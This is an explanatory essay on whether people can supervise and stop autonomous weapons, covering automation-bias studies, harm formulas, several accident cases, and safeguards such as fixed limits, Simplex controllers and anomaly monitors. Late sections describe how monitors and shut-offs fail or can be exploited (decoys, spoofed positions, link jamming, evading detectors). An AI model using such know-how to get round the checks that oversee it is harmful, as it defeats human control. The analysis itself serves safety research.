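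A display can show an automated system's confidence in its output. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested such a display with 30 flight instructors in a simulator, using an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Tove Helldin and colleagues found that drivers who could see an automated car's uncertainty took over faster when it could no longer drive itself. They also spent more time looking away from the road, presumably because they relied on the display to show when they needed to look back.

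A confidence display helps a supervisor only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong. Some neural networks have labelled static as animals with high confidence, and a display would have shown the supervisor that high score. An enemy who can deceive a weapon might also be able to make it confident in its mistake. Testers would have to check the display under deception as well as in ordinary use before fielding it.

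Explaining an AI's answers has helped people catch its mistakes in some experiments but not in others. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online workers judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made the workers more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations did help in a study of 731 people solving mazes, when they made a wrong answer much easier to spot. In a weapon system, a sentence on why a contact is hostile would probably do more to persuade the operator than to inform them. Showing that the contact is climbing, or flying at an airliner's speed, gives the operator something to check.

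Designers can also make people think before they accept a machine's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that 199 online participants followed wrong advice less often when they had to make their own decision first or wait before seeing the advice, though they liked these designs least. There would be time for this when a drone is searching for vehicles, but not when a ship is under missile attack. Deciding first is also not always enough. Holbrook's participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

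The simplest but most expensive remedy is to give each person fewer machines. An army with 1,000 weapons in the air would need 63 supervisors at 16 weapons each, 84 at 12 and 125 at 8, plus more for each additional shift. A person with too little to do may also lose concentration, as Mackworth's servicemen did.

### How well students and simulators stand in for crews

Participants with something at stake may be harder to mislead than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. All four of those tested experts on work like their own, while five of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

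Expertise does not reliably protect against this harm, however. Three of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined used experts. The harm from automation did not clearly differ between experts and students, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex workplaces, doubt that anyone can use laboratory data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, and they share Perrow's view that such systems differ in kind from simple ones.

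In other ways, laboratory experiments probably overstate how well people supervise automation. The students in the air traffic experiment saw one conflict in five go wrong over an hour and a half, so they had good reason to stay alert, unlike a crew whose software has been right for a year. Participants also arrive rested and expecting something to happen, and they know that waiting will not kill them, whereas a Patriot crew that sees a missile symbol coming straight at it knows that waiting could.

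The size of an effect in these studies is therefore weak evidence of how a crew would perform in combat. A trained operator would not necessarily give way to 28 percent of contradictions or take 12.1 seconds longer to recover. The direction of the effect is more dependable, because people who mostly watch a machine have been slower to recover from its failures in several kinds of task, among pilots as well as students.

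### An experiment with real crews

Armed forces could settle much of this by running experiments with their own crews and consoles during exercises that last for weeks. The simulator would unexpectedly label a friendly aircraft as hostile. Some randomly chosen crews would have to approve each attack, while others could only halt the weapon. Other randomly chosen crews would test training on failures, a display of the system's confidence, or fewer weapons per person. The simulation would also have to include enemy missiles, because otherwise crews could score perfectly by never firing.

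The researchers would time detection, diagnosis, decision and execution separately. They could then identify crews that halted the weapon quickly but for the wrong reason, which matters if those crews are about to switch it back on.

A crew can be fully surprised only once, so the number of crews limits the experiment. If half of crews stop a failing weapon in time without a remedy and three-quarters do with one, researchers would need about 58 crews in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An army could test that many over several years of exercises, or sooner by sharing the work with allies who use the same system. It could not reproduce the fear of being killed, but it could test crews after a night without sleep to see how much of the remedy's benefit remains.

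## How much harm a failure does before anyone can respond

A crew that takes 40 seconds to stop a failing weapon may prevent most of the harm it could do or none of it, depending on how fast the weapon attacks and how much ammunition it carries. A rough formula combines these quantities:

wrongful attacks ≈ *N* × the smaller of (*r* × *T*) and *M*

Here *r* is the number of attacks per second, *T* is the response time in seconds, *M* is the number of munitions each weapon carries, and *N* is the number of weapons with the same fault.

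Suppose a weapon carries 12 munitions and its crew need 40 seconds to stop it. If it attacks every 10 seconds, it makes 4 wrongful attacks. If it attacks every 2 seconds, it has time for 20 but runs out of munitions after 12. The table also shows a faster and a slower response, and what happens when 50 identical weapons all fail at once.

| Response time | One weapon, attacking every 10 seconds | One weapon, attacking every 2 seconds | 50 weapons, attacking every 10 seconds | 50 weapons, attacking every 2 seconds |
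|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| 40 seconds | 4 | 12 | 200 | 600 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 12 | 600 | 600 |

The faster weapon is empty after 24 seconds, so better training and displays reduce the harm only if they bring the crew's response time below that. Cutting the response time from 40 seconds to 30 would prevent no attacks, but cutting it to 10 would prevent 7 of the 12. A crew may also need more than 40 seconds. Drivers in experiments responded to an alarm within a few seconds but needed far longer to understand the traffic around them, and the officer on the cruiser Gettysburg took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

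The figures for 50 weapons assume that one command stops them all. If the operator has to halt them one at a time, at five seconds each, the slower weapons make about 530 wrongful attacks instead of 200, because most of them run out of ammunition before the operator reaches them.

The formula gives something close to a worst case, in which every attack is wrong and another wrong target is always within reach. A weapon that fails only when it meets one type of friendly aircraft will do less harm if few of them are flying. But if a crew reloads a weapon without noticing the fault, it can make more attacks than its original ammunition allowed.

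A failing weapon can also do harm without attacking anyone. Scharre credits John Borrie with comparing an autonomous weapon that no longer obeys commands to a "mad guard dog". Its own side has to keep away from it, so it closes off an area much as a minefield would.

### Four ways to attack a radar

When nobody can respond, the weapon's design and how its crew uses it determine the most harm it can do. Scharre's comparison of a HARM and a Harpy with the same flaw also includes two hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base, one that needs a person to approve each target and one that selects targets without approval.

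| Weapon | Time in the air | Who chooses the target | Most wrongful attacks in one flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | The crew | 1 |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | The weapon | 1 |
| Drone that asks for approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | A person, from the drone's suggestions | 1, if the person then refuses the rest |
| Drone that chooses for itself | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | The drone | As many as it has missiles |

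Suppose a searching weapon comes across a friendly radar once every five hours on average and always mistakes it for an enemy one. The chance of at least one such meeting in *t* hours is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/5)

The chance of a wrongful attack is 39 percent for a Harpy that searches for 2.5 hours. For a HARM, it would be 1.5 percent even if the missile could scan as wide an area, which it cannot. A drone that chooses its own targets, carries four missiles and flies for 20 hours would make about three wrongful attacks per flight on average.

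The harm also depends on how many weapons a crew launches at once. If a crew launches 50 Harpies together, each over a different area, about 20 will hit friendly radars, and the crew may be unable to recall the others once the first has gone wrong. If it launches five at a time and waits for the results of each group, it will probably lose about two radars before it stops. But launching all ten groups would take more than a day, by which time the enemy may have moved its radars.

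### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled anti-aircraft guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. Their crews were firing at targets on the ground up to two kilometres away. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung to the left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

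Accounts differ on how many rounds the gun fired and how quickly. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, said one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) says the burst lasted an eighth of a second. An early press report that the gun emptied two 250-round magazines is almost certainly wrong, since Lekota said a magazine held 137 rounds. One barrel of this type fires about nine rounds a second, so eight shells in roughly a second seems most plausible.

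In every version except the early press report, the crew had no time to do anything. The average driver takes 2.7 seconds to react to an alarm. Even if a gunner had reacted that fast, one barrel could have fired about 25 shells first.

The army's inquiry and the police both ruled out a software fault, which some had suspected after the accident. The crews had set the guns to manual, so this gun was not choosing targets. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the inquiry found a break between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that switches it between hand and motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

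The case is therefore evidence of how quickly a failure can do harm, but offers little evidence about machine judgement. The harm also depended on where people were standing. If nobody had been beside the gun, the same movement would have wasted a few shells but killed no one. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, told Engelbrecht that end-stops, which limit how far a gun can turn, would have prevented the deaths but had apparently not been in place.

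### The five-second pause of 2010

Financial markets can also fail too fast for people to respond, and one exchange had set up an automatic trading pause for such failures. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the SEC, the American securities regulator, and its counterpart for futures.

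A fund's program took about 20 minutes to complete a sale of E-minis that would normally have taken hours. E-minis are contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. Other programs, which trade many times a second, bought and sold 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28, software at the exchange, CME, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

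The five-second trading pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the market crash, but it could work without a diagnosis. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so one fall can trigger the sales that cause the next. FIA, a futures industry association, explains that the pause lets new orders arrive and meet those sales before trading resumes.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, testified that E-minis stopped falling at the pause, while the share market, which had no such pause, kept dropping steeply. The company had an interest in praising its software, and buyers might have returned then anyway. But the two markets had moved almost together until that point, so the comparison is fairly persuasive. CME Group urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere.

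Stock prices still fall suddenly despite the automatic trading halts that regulators later introduced. Scharre reports that exchanges triggered more than 1,000 halts on one day in August 2015. Each halt briefly delays trading to keep a fall from causing further falls. After the 2010 crash, exchanges also undid some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but an army cannot undo a missile strike.

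### Knight Capital's mistaken repair

On 1 August 2012, staff at the American trading firm Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop a failing system and made the failure worse, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That code had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 programmers had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the old code, so it no longer stopped at that point. The new code also reused the setting that had once switched the old code on.

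When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders and lost over $460 million, an average of about $170,000 for each second of the failure.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent all of this. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails with an error message that named the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, lagged behind events and could not stop the orders.

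The technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because they suspected the latest change. This activated the old code on those servers too, so *N* in the formula rose from one to eight during the response time. An army could make the same mistake if it blamed a software update for one battery's error and restored the previous version on every battery.

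At Lohatla nobody could have acted in time, but Knight's staff could have disconnected the servers within minutes and looked for the cause afterwards. The SEC faulted the firm for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect. The decision should have been easier for Knight than for a crew under attack, since disconnecting would have cost the firm only some business.

### Why opposing armies have no shared pause

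In a 2018 Foreign Policy article, Scharre used the term "flash war" for the military equivalent of the 2010 crash. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws the same parallel.

A simple model shows what such a war would require. Suppose each attack provokes *k* automatic attacks in return, each of those provokes *k* more, and so on. After *n* rounds of replies, the total is

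1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ

If *k* is one half, the total never reaches 2 and the exchange dies out. If *k* is 2, ten rounds of replies bring the total to 2,047, unless the weapons run out first. At five seconds a round, the ten rounds take 50 seconds.

An exchange can pause a market because every order passes through its computers and traders accept its rules as a condition of trading. The weapons of two enemies share no such computer, and neither side would let an outsider switch off its defences. Even if both wanted a pause, the side that stopped first would be open to attack. A missile at Mach 3 covers about five kilometres in five seconds, which is too little time for either side to check that the other has stopped. An enemy who knew what triggered the pause could also trigger it and then attack.

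Talking to the other government would be too slow and might not help. The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline in 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system that Petrov was monitoring showed five incoming missiles. But Scharre points out that the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one, so the Soviets would have learned little by asking.

Governments could still agree on limits in advance. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that in September 2026, after 12 years of talks in Geneva, they agreed on a text about what autonomous weapons are and what limits should apply to them. A treaty based on that text might make a flash war less likely to start, but would not let anyone stop one.

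Each army can also keep its own *k* low without the enemy's consent. It might let a ship shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require a person to approve any attack on the launchers. Destroying a missile in the air kills nobody and gives the enemy little to retaliate for. However, the launchers may fire again while the person decides.

The danger is greatest before a war has begun. A Harpy cannot come back, so launching one is already a decision to use force. But a reusable drone that chooses its own targets might start a war while on patrol. Requiring human approval to attack until fighting has begun would remove that risk, though an enemy who struck first could destroy some drones before humans authorized them to fire.

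No publicly known battle has escalated in this way, so the case for a flash war rests on an analogy with automated trading. The analogy is imperfect, because programs can trade thousands of times a second, while missiles take time to fly and forces take time to reload. But if each reply took a minute to arrive, ten rounds would last ten minutes, which is still too fast for two governments to work out that the first attack was a mistake. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre asked how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed.

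### The drones over Zaporizhzhia

A missing radio link, like speed, can prevent a person from responding. On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones with no radio link to an operator flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. At 120 kilometres an hour, the flight from the front alone would take seven minutes, which would give an operator with a link plenty of time to watch a drone and call it off.

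Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes how the drones are thought to work. An operator programs the route to a general target, and on arrival the software picks out an object it has learned to recognise, in this case probably propane tanks. One drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

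The evidence that nobody was steering the drones is strong, but it comes from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian investigators found video cameras but no antennas in the wreckage, and air-defence officials detected no radio signals from the group. The drones' small computers were not encrypted, so specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code that specified what to attack. Reporters saw two similar drones, but the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drones chose their own targets (Outlook India, 2026).

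It is less clear that the machine's choice of target caused the deaths. The drone seems to have failed to clear a building on its way to the tanks, and a pilot steering by video might have hit it too. But a pilot with a working link could at least have tried to turn away. The operators gave up that chance to get drones that the Ukrainians could not jam.

Each drone carried one warhead, so this group could make at most about six wrongful attacks. The operators could correct the failure only by holding back the next wave, and to do that they had to know what had gone wrong. Operators of drones that transmit nothing would have had to learn of the deaths from another source, such as a reconnaissance drone or the news.

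Defenders' countermeasures could add to the danger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This may save the tanks, but a drone that cannot recognize them might hit something else nearby, and nobody would be able to stop it.

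### Which weapons leave time for a person

A person can prevent a second wrongful attack only if a command can reach the weapon and the response time is shorter than the interval between attacks. The weapons discussed so far differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Weapon | Time between attacks | What a person can do once it starts to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid-firing gun | About a tenth of a second between rounds | Almost nothing during the first burst |
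| Missile battery in automatic mode | Seconds | Halt it, probably after more than one launch |
| Battery that waits for approval | As long as the person takes | Refuse the next attack, if they know the last one was wrong |
| Drone searching a wide area, with a working link | Often minutes or hours | Halt it before it finds another target |
| Drone without a link | Irrelevant | Hold back later launches |

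Supervision is therefore most useful for weapons that search slowly and stay in contact with their operators, which are also the weapons that militaries have the least reason to leave unsupervised. Guns and missile batteries that defend against fast attacks have the strongest military case for automatic fire, and supervision helps least with them. Their operators have to limit the harm beforehand by keeping friendly aircraft out of the area, restricting the arc of fire or loading less ammunition, and each of these measures makes the defence weaker or less convenient.

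Scharre thinks that human involvement kept Patriot's failures in 2003 from becoming mass fratricide. The conditions that led a battery to mistake the Tornado for a missile could easily have recurred, and a battery that nobody could halt might have fired each time. This is plausible, because commanders did change their procedures after the first shootdown. But the new procedure helped to cause the second shootdown ten days later, so time to respond reduces harm only if people make the right correction.

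The operator's distance from the weapon matters as well as time. The crews of today's supervised weapons are usually on the same ship or base as the weapon, so they can disable it by hand if its controls stop working. Someone supervising a battery from hundreds of kilometres away has to rely on software and a communications link, which an enemy who has hacked the battery may already have disabled.

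## Whether a failing weapon can be made to stop itself

A failing weapon's own equipment may be able to stop it when people are too slow or too far away to do so. A fixed limit or a run-time monitor needs no radio link and can act within a fraction of a second. But somebody has to decide beforehand what will trigger it and what the weapon will do next.

### Limits on area, time and number of attacks

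Some safeguards enforce fixed limits without trying to detect a failure. Before launch, the crew enter a boundary on the map, a time at which the weapon must stop attacking, and a maximum number of attacks. Before each shot, a small separate program compares the weapon's position, clock and shot count with these limits, and blocks the firing circuit if any limit has been passed. Errors in the target-recognition software do not affect this check.

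The shot count caps the number of wrongful attacks, while the other two limits reduce the number of wrong targets the weapon encounters. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, scans a strip 2 kilometres wide, and would mistake one civilian vehicle in every 50 square kilometres for a target. In two hours it scans 400 square kilometres and passes about eight such vehicles. With a limit of 30 minutes it passes about two, and if it may attack only once, it can hit at most one of them.

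A boundary needs a margin. If jamming means the drone's estimate of its position could be off by up to 200 metres, and it travels 150 metres further while turning round, it has to start turning at least 350 metres inside the line. If it carries missiles, the program must also check where each missile will land, because a drone inside the boundary can hit something outside it.

The limits must also keep working when the rest of the software changes. Programmers at Knight Capital accidentally disabled such a limit when they moved a counter. A weapon's shot counter is safer on a separate circuit that software updates do not touch. End-stops, which were apparently missing at Lohatla, are even safer because a steel block limits how far a gun can turn even if its gearbox has broken.

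### Weapons that expire

Governments have required some weapons to disable themselves for more than a century. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after their users lose control of them. It also prohibits torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, sets standards for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

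Mines can meet the second standard with a backup. A self-destruct mechanism detonates the mine. If that fails, the mine eventually deactivates when its battery runs down, which doesn't depend on any mechanism working. If 10 percent of mines fail to self-destruct, 1 percent have batteries that last too long, and the two faults are independent, then 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, remain dangerous. More would remain dangerous if the faults shared a cause, such as cold weather that both stiffened the detonator and preserved the battery.

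Self-destruct mechanisms can also do worse in war than in tests. Supporters of the M85, an Israeli cluster bomblet with such a mechanism, expected about 1 percent to remain unexploded. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Norwegian People's Aid and two partner organisations examined areas where M85s had landed and estimated that about 10 percent had failed to explode.

Expiry works well for a mine that would otherwise endanger people for years, or a drone that has lost its way home. It does little about a weapon that fails early, because a drone set to destroy itself after two hours may have fired all its missiles in the first ten minutes.

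### How a fighter avoids the ground

The best-known example of a machine successfully overriding its operator is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious after a hard turn. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the system flies the aircraft itself.

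Its computer repeatedly calculates the path the F-16 would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at once, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to cut into a safety margin above the ground, the system takes the controls. It hands them back when the aircraft is clear. A rough formula for the height an aircraft loses in such a recovery is

*h* ≈ *v* *t* sin *γ* + *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / (*g*(*n* − 1))

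where *v* is its speed, *γ* the angle of the dive, *t* the time it takes to roll upright, *g* the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and *n* the force of the pull-up in multiples of gravity. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second, which takes one second to roll upright and then pulls up at 5 g, loses about 640 metres. If it is 2,000 metres above flat ground, the computer can leave the pilot alone.

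The system works because every quantity in the formula can be measured and because climbing is nearly always safe. It can wait until an alert pilot would already have acted, so it seldom interrupts someone who is flying low on purpose. Its developers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering.

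In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out over Arizona and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but the aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system had begun to pull it up by the time he came round. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots. But it depends on its map, so it will not react to a new radio mast that nobody has added.

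### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex, a general version of this idea. A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them.

Engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. While the machine runs, the switch predicts the worst state that each command from the complex controller could lead to before the next check. If that state is inside the recovery region, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Engineers need to know only that the switch will act while recovery is still possible, not why the complex controller might fail. Sha's example from everyday use was the Boeing 777, whose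 advanced flight controls have a backup based on those of the older 747.

This partly answers Perrow's objection that safeguards add complexity, because the simple controller can ignore most of what the complex one does. It would work well for controlling an autonomous weapon's movements. If navigation software steered a drone toward the edge of its permitted area, a basic autopilot could turn the drone round.

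Target selection is different because a simple controller that could reliably tell a tank from an ambulance would make the complex one unnecessary. In practice, the simple controller can therefore only refuse to attack or apply cruder rules.

### Recognising a wrong attack

No instrument measures whether an aircraft is friendly the way an altimeter measures height, so a monitor has to infer it and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a weapon's decisions to attack is wrong, and a monitor catches 95 percent of these errors but also raises an alarm at 1 percent of correct decisions. In 100,000 decisions, the monitor would on average catch 95 errors, miss 5, and raise 999 false alarms.

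| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real. For half of them to be real, the monitor would have to raise an alarm on fewer than 1 in 1,000 correct decisions.

If the monitor passes its alarms to an operator, that person will see about ten false alarms for every real one and may start to dismiss them all. If it blocks the shot automatically, wrongful attacks fall from 100 to 5, but it also blocks 999 proper attacks. A force hunting supply trucks could easily accept that, but a ship firing at incoming missiles could not.

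The monitor's alarms are more reliable when the weapon is failing badly. If a fault makes half of all decisions wrong, about 99 percent of alarms are real. Designers could therefore have the monitor block any shot that triggers an alarm but shut the weapon down only after alarms at three of the last ten decisions. A healthy weapon would reach that threshold in about 1 in 7,000 sets of ten decisions, while the faulty weapon would have a 93 percent chance of reaching it in its first ten. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but a bank of fog could set off several in a row.

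The 95 percent figure is also too high if the monitor uses the same information as the weapon. The monitor needs to be right when the weapon is wrong, but two programs that study the same blurred image are likely to make the same mistake. If the monitor has better information, designers would normally give that information to the targeting software too.

Some wrong attacks involve a quantity that a separate program could check. Near Karbala, a monitor could have automatically checked the target's speed, which the Patriot crew never did, though this would not have helped if the speed reading was false. On the Vincennes, a rule to hold fire whenever the crew's report contradicted the altitude recorded by Aegis might have saved Flight 655. The same rule would not have saved the British Tornado, because its measured path matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

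### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Engineers may be able to detect that a weapon's input is unlike its training data even if they cannot define a wrong target. In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that image classifiers tend to assign lower confidence to unfamiliar images, so a program can flag low-confidence images. Other detectors compare the outputs of several separately trained networks and raise an alarm when they differ, or measure how far an image is from the training examples.

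These methods can fail badly. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained models to estimate how typical an image was of a collection of animal and vehicle pictures. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more typical than the pictures in the collection. Detection is harder still when an opponent is trying to evade it. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier, and found ways to evade all ten.

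A detector that stops a weapon when its input is unfamiliar can block proper attacks and miss mistakes. A tank under a new kind of camouflage is unfamiliar but a proper target, while an ambulance built on an army truck chassis may look familiar. In the first weeks of a war, a strict detector might stop the weapon most of the time. Such a detector is better suited to triggering human review on a drone with a working link than to controlling, on its own, whether a ship's gun fires.

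### What counts as safe under attack

A monitor needs a safe action to trigger when the machine fails. A rocket that strays from its planned corridor over the sea can blow itself up, and SpaceX has used an onboard computer to make that decision since 2017. Self-destruction can still take time. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the rocket held together for roughly 40 seconds after the destruct charges fired.

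Stopping a weapon that protects people is not always safe. Suppose a monitor with the figures above raises an alarm on a ship with 300 people aboard. If the ship fires anyway, there is a 9 percent chance that it will destroy a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, an expected loss of 0.18 lives. If holding fire brings a 1 percent chance that a missile kills everyone aboard, the expected loss is 3 lives, and the ship should fire. In a quiet week, when the chance of a missile is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from holding fire is 0.003 lives, and holding fire is clearly better. The monitor cannot detect which situation the ship is in, so the captain has to set the monitor's response before the fight, as Aegis captains already do for the rest of the system.

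The choice is not always between firing freely and not firing. Different weapons could have different fallbacks.

| Weapon | Possible fallback | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable drone searching for vehicles | Stop attacking and fly home | The enemy may learn how to trigger it |
| One-way drone | Dive into a place the crew chose as empty | Someone may be there by then |
| Ship's automatic gun | Fire only at low, fast objects heading for the ship | Slower attackers get through |
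| Missile battery with a trained crew | Wait for approval of each shot | The crew may be too slow or may approve a mistake |

A fallback that keeps firing can still kill the wrong people, particularly if its rules are crude. The Patriot criteria that the Tornado met were simple rules of this kind.

### How an enemy could use a shut-off

If a weapon stops itself under certain conditions, an enemy can try to create those conditions. They might send oddly shaped decoys to set off a detector of unfamiliar input, then attack while the weapon is idle. They could send eight cheap drones against a gun that needs fresh permission after eight engagements, then attack while it waits for permission. They might also broadcast false satellite signals to make a drone register its position as outside its permitted area.

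A remote stop command needs a secret code, because otherwise the enemy could send it. But a fault in the code system can then leave the weapon's owners unable to stop it. The airfield gun with the slow clock, for example, might reject a genuine order to cease fire. Designers could make the weapon check stop commands less strictly than permission to fire, for example by also accepting the previous day's code, but that gives the enemy longer to use a stolen code.

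Some weapons are designed to keep attacking only while they receive regular messages telling them to continue, so losing the link stops them. If a weapon attacks every ten seconds and can go 30 seconds without a message, it can make about three attacks after its crew stop sending, but the enemy can stop it by jamming the link for half a minute. Extending the limit to ten minutes would keep brief jamming from stopping the weapon, but would give a failing one time for 60 attacks, if it had enough ammunition.

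Blocking individual shots gives an enemy less to exploit than a complete shutdown does, because the enemy must then make every missile look harmless. A missile that imitates an airliner's speed and height is slower and easier to see, which helps the defender. A complete shutdown is easier to justify before a war, when leaving a weapon idle carries little risk and one mistaken attack could start the fighting.

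### Drone boats that would not stop, or stopped in the wrong place

The US Navy had several accidents in 2025 while testing uncrewed boats. In one, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Hehir (2026) writes in the opinion article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the "rogue" drone was out of human control for only three minutes and that the Coast Guard rescued the captain.

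Some weeks later, in a test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix its software, another drone boat hit its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained video of the collision, reported in August 2025 that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The problem therefore seems to have been poor integration, which makes "rogue" a misleading description.

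A switch on the towing gear that cut the engine whenever a line was attached would probably have prevented the capsizing, since there is no reason to run the engine under tow. This kind of monitor works without any information about the software. The collision is harder to prevent this way because the first boat had already stopped. Only the second boat could have avoided the accident, by detecting the first and turning away.

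A fail-safe caused trouble in another exercise off California, in May 2025. According to the Wall Street Journal, more than a dozen drone boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, as their designers intended, which left them stopped where other vessels could have hit them. This common-mode failure was more serious than a single boat idling, and in a battle the boats would have been an easy target.

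These boat accidents suggest that armed forces cannot yet reliably make an autonomous vehicle stop when and where it should, which is an easier problem than targeting. They are not evidence about targeting itself, because none of the boats attacked anything.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

Governments discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW have considered making several of these mechanisms a common standard. In the first week of September, the treaty's 128 member states adopted a text by consensus. The text is not binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports, but could be the starting point for a treaty.

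The expert group's earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called on states to ensure that users could deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapon had a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Under the draft, states should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly", including by learning as it operates, without human intervention.

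This draft did not define "timely", which matters because a gun can do all its harm in a second. The "and/or" also meant that a drone nobody could recall would satisfy the clause on deactivation if it destroyed itself at the end of its flight.

The clause on deactivation probably survived in some form. In a statement on the text under debate, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to retain the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, along with assurances that only a human could change its targets and mission parameters. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), published after the text was adopted, lists what the final version removed, and neither measure is on that list.

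The limit on the number of engagements had disappeared from the draft by the last week of talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, records the ICRC joining Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking for it to be restored. The ICRC's delegate considered it useful and concrete guidance, not a repetition of the other limits. It does add something to them, because a weapon with 12 missiles can make 12 wrongful attacks within a small area and a short time, and only a limit on the number of attacks would prevent that.

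The wording on self-modification changed more than the substance. When introducing the revised draft of 3 September, the chair said it used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript. For an engineer, "material" is hardly more exact. A weapon that learns to accept slightly less certain targets each day might never make a single material change, yet behave very differently after a month. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the clause to allow a weapon to act by itself within parameters a person has already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. The United Nations transcript of that session shows no reply from other delegations.

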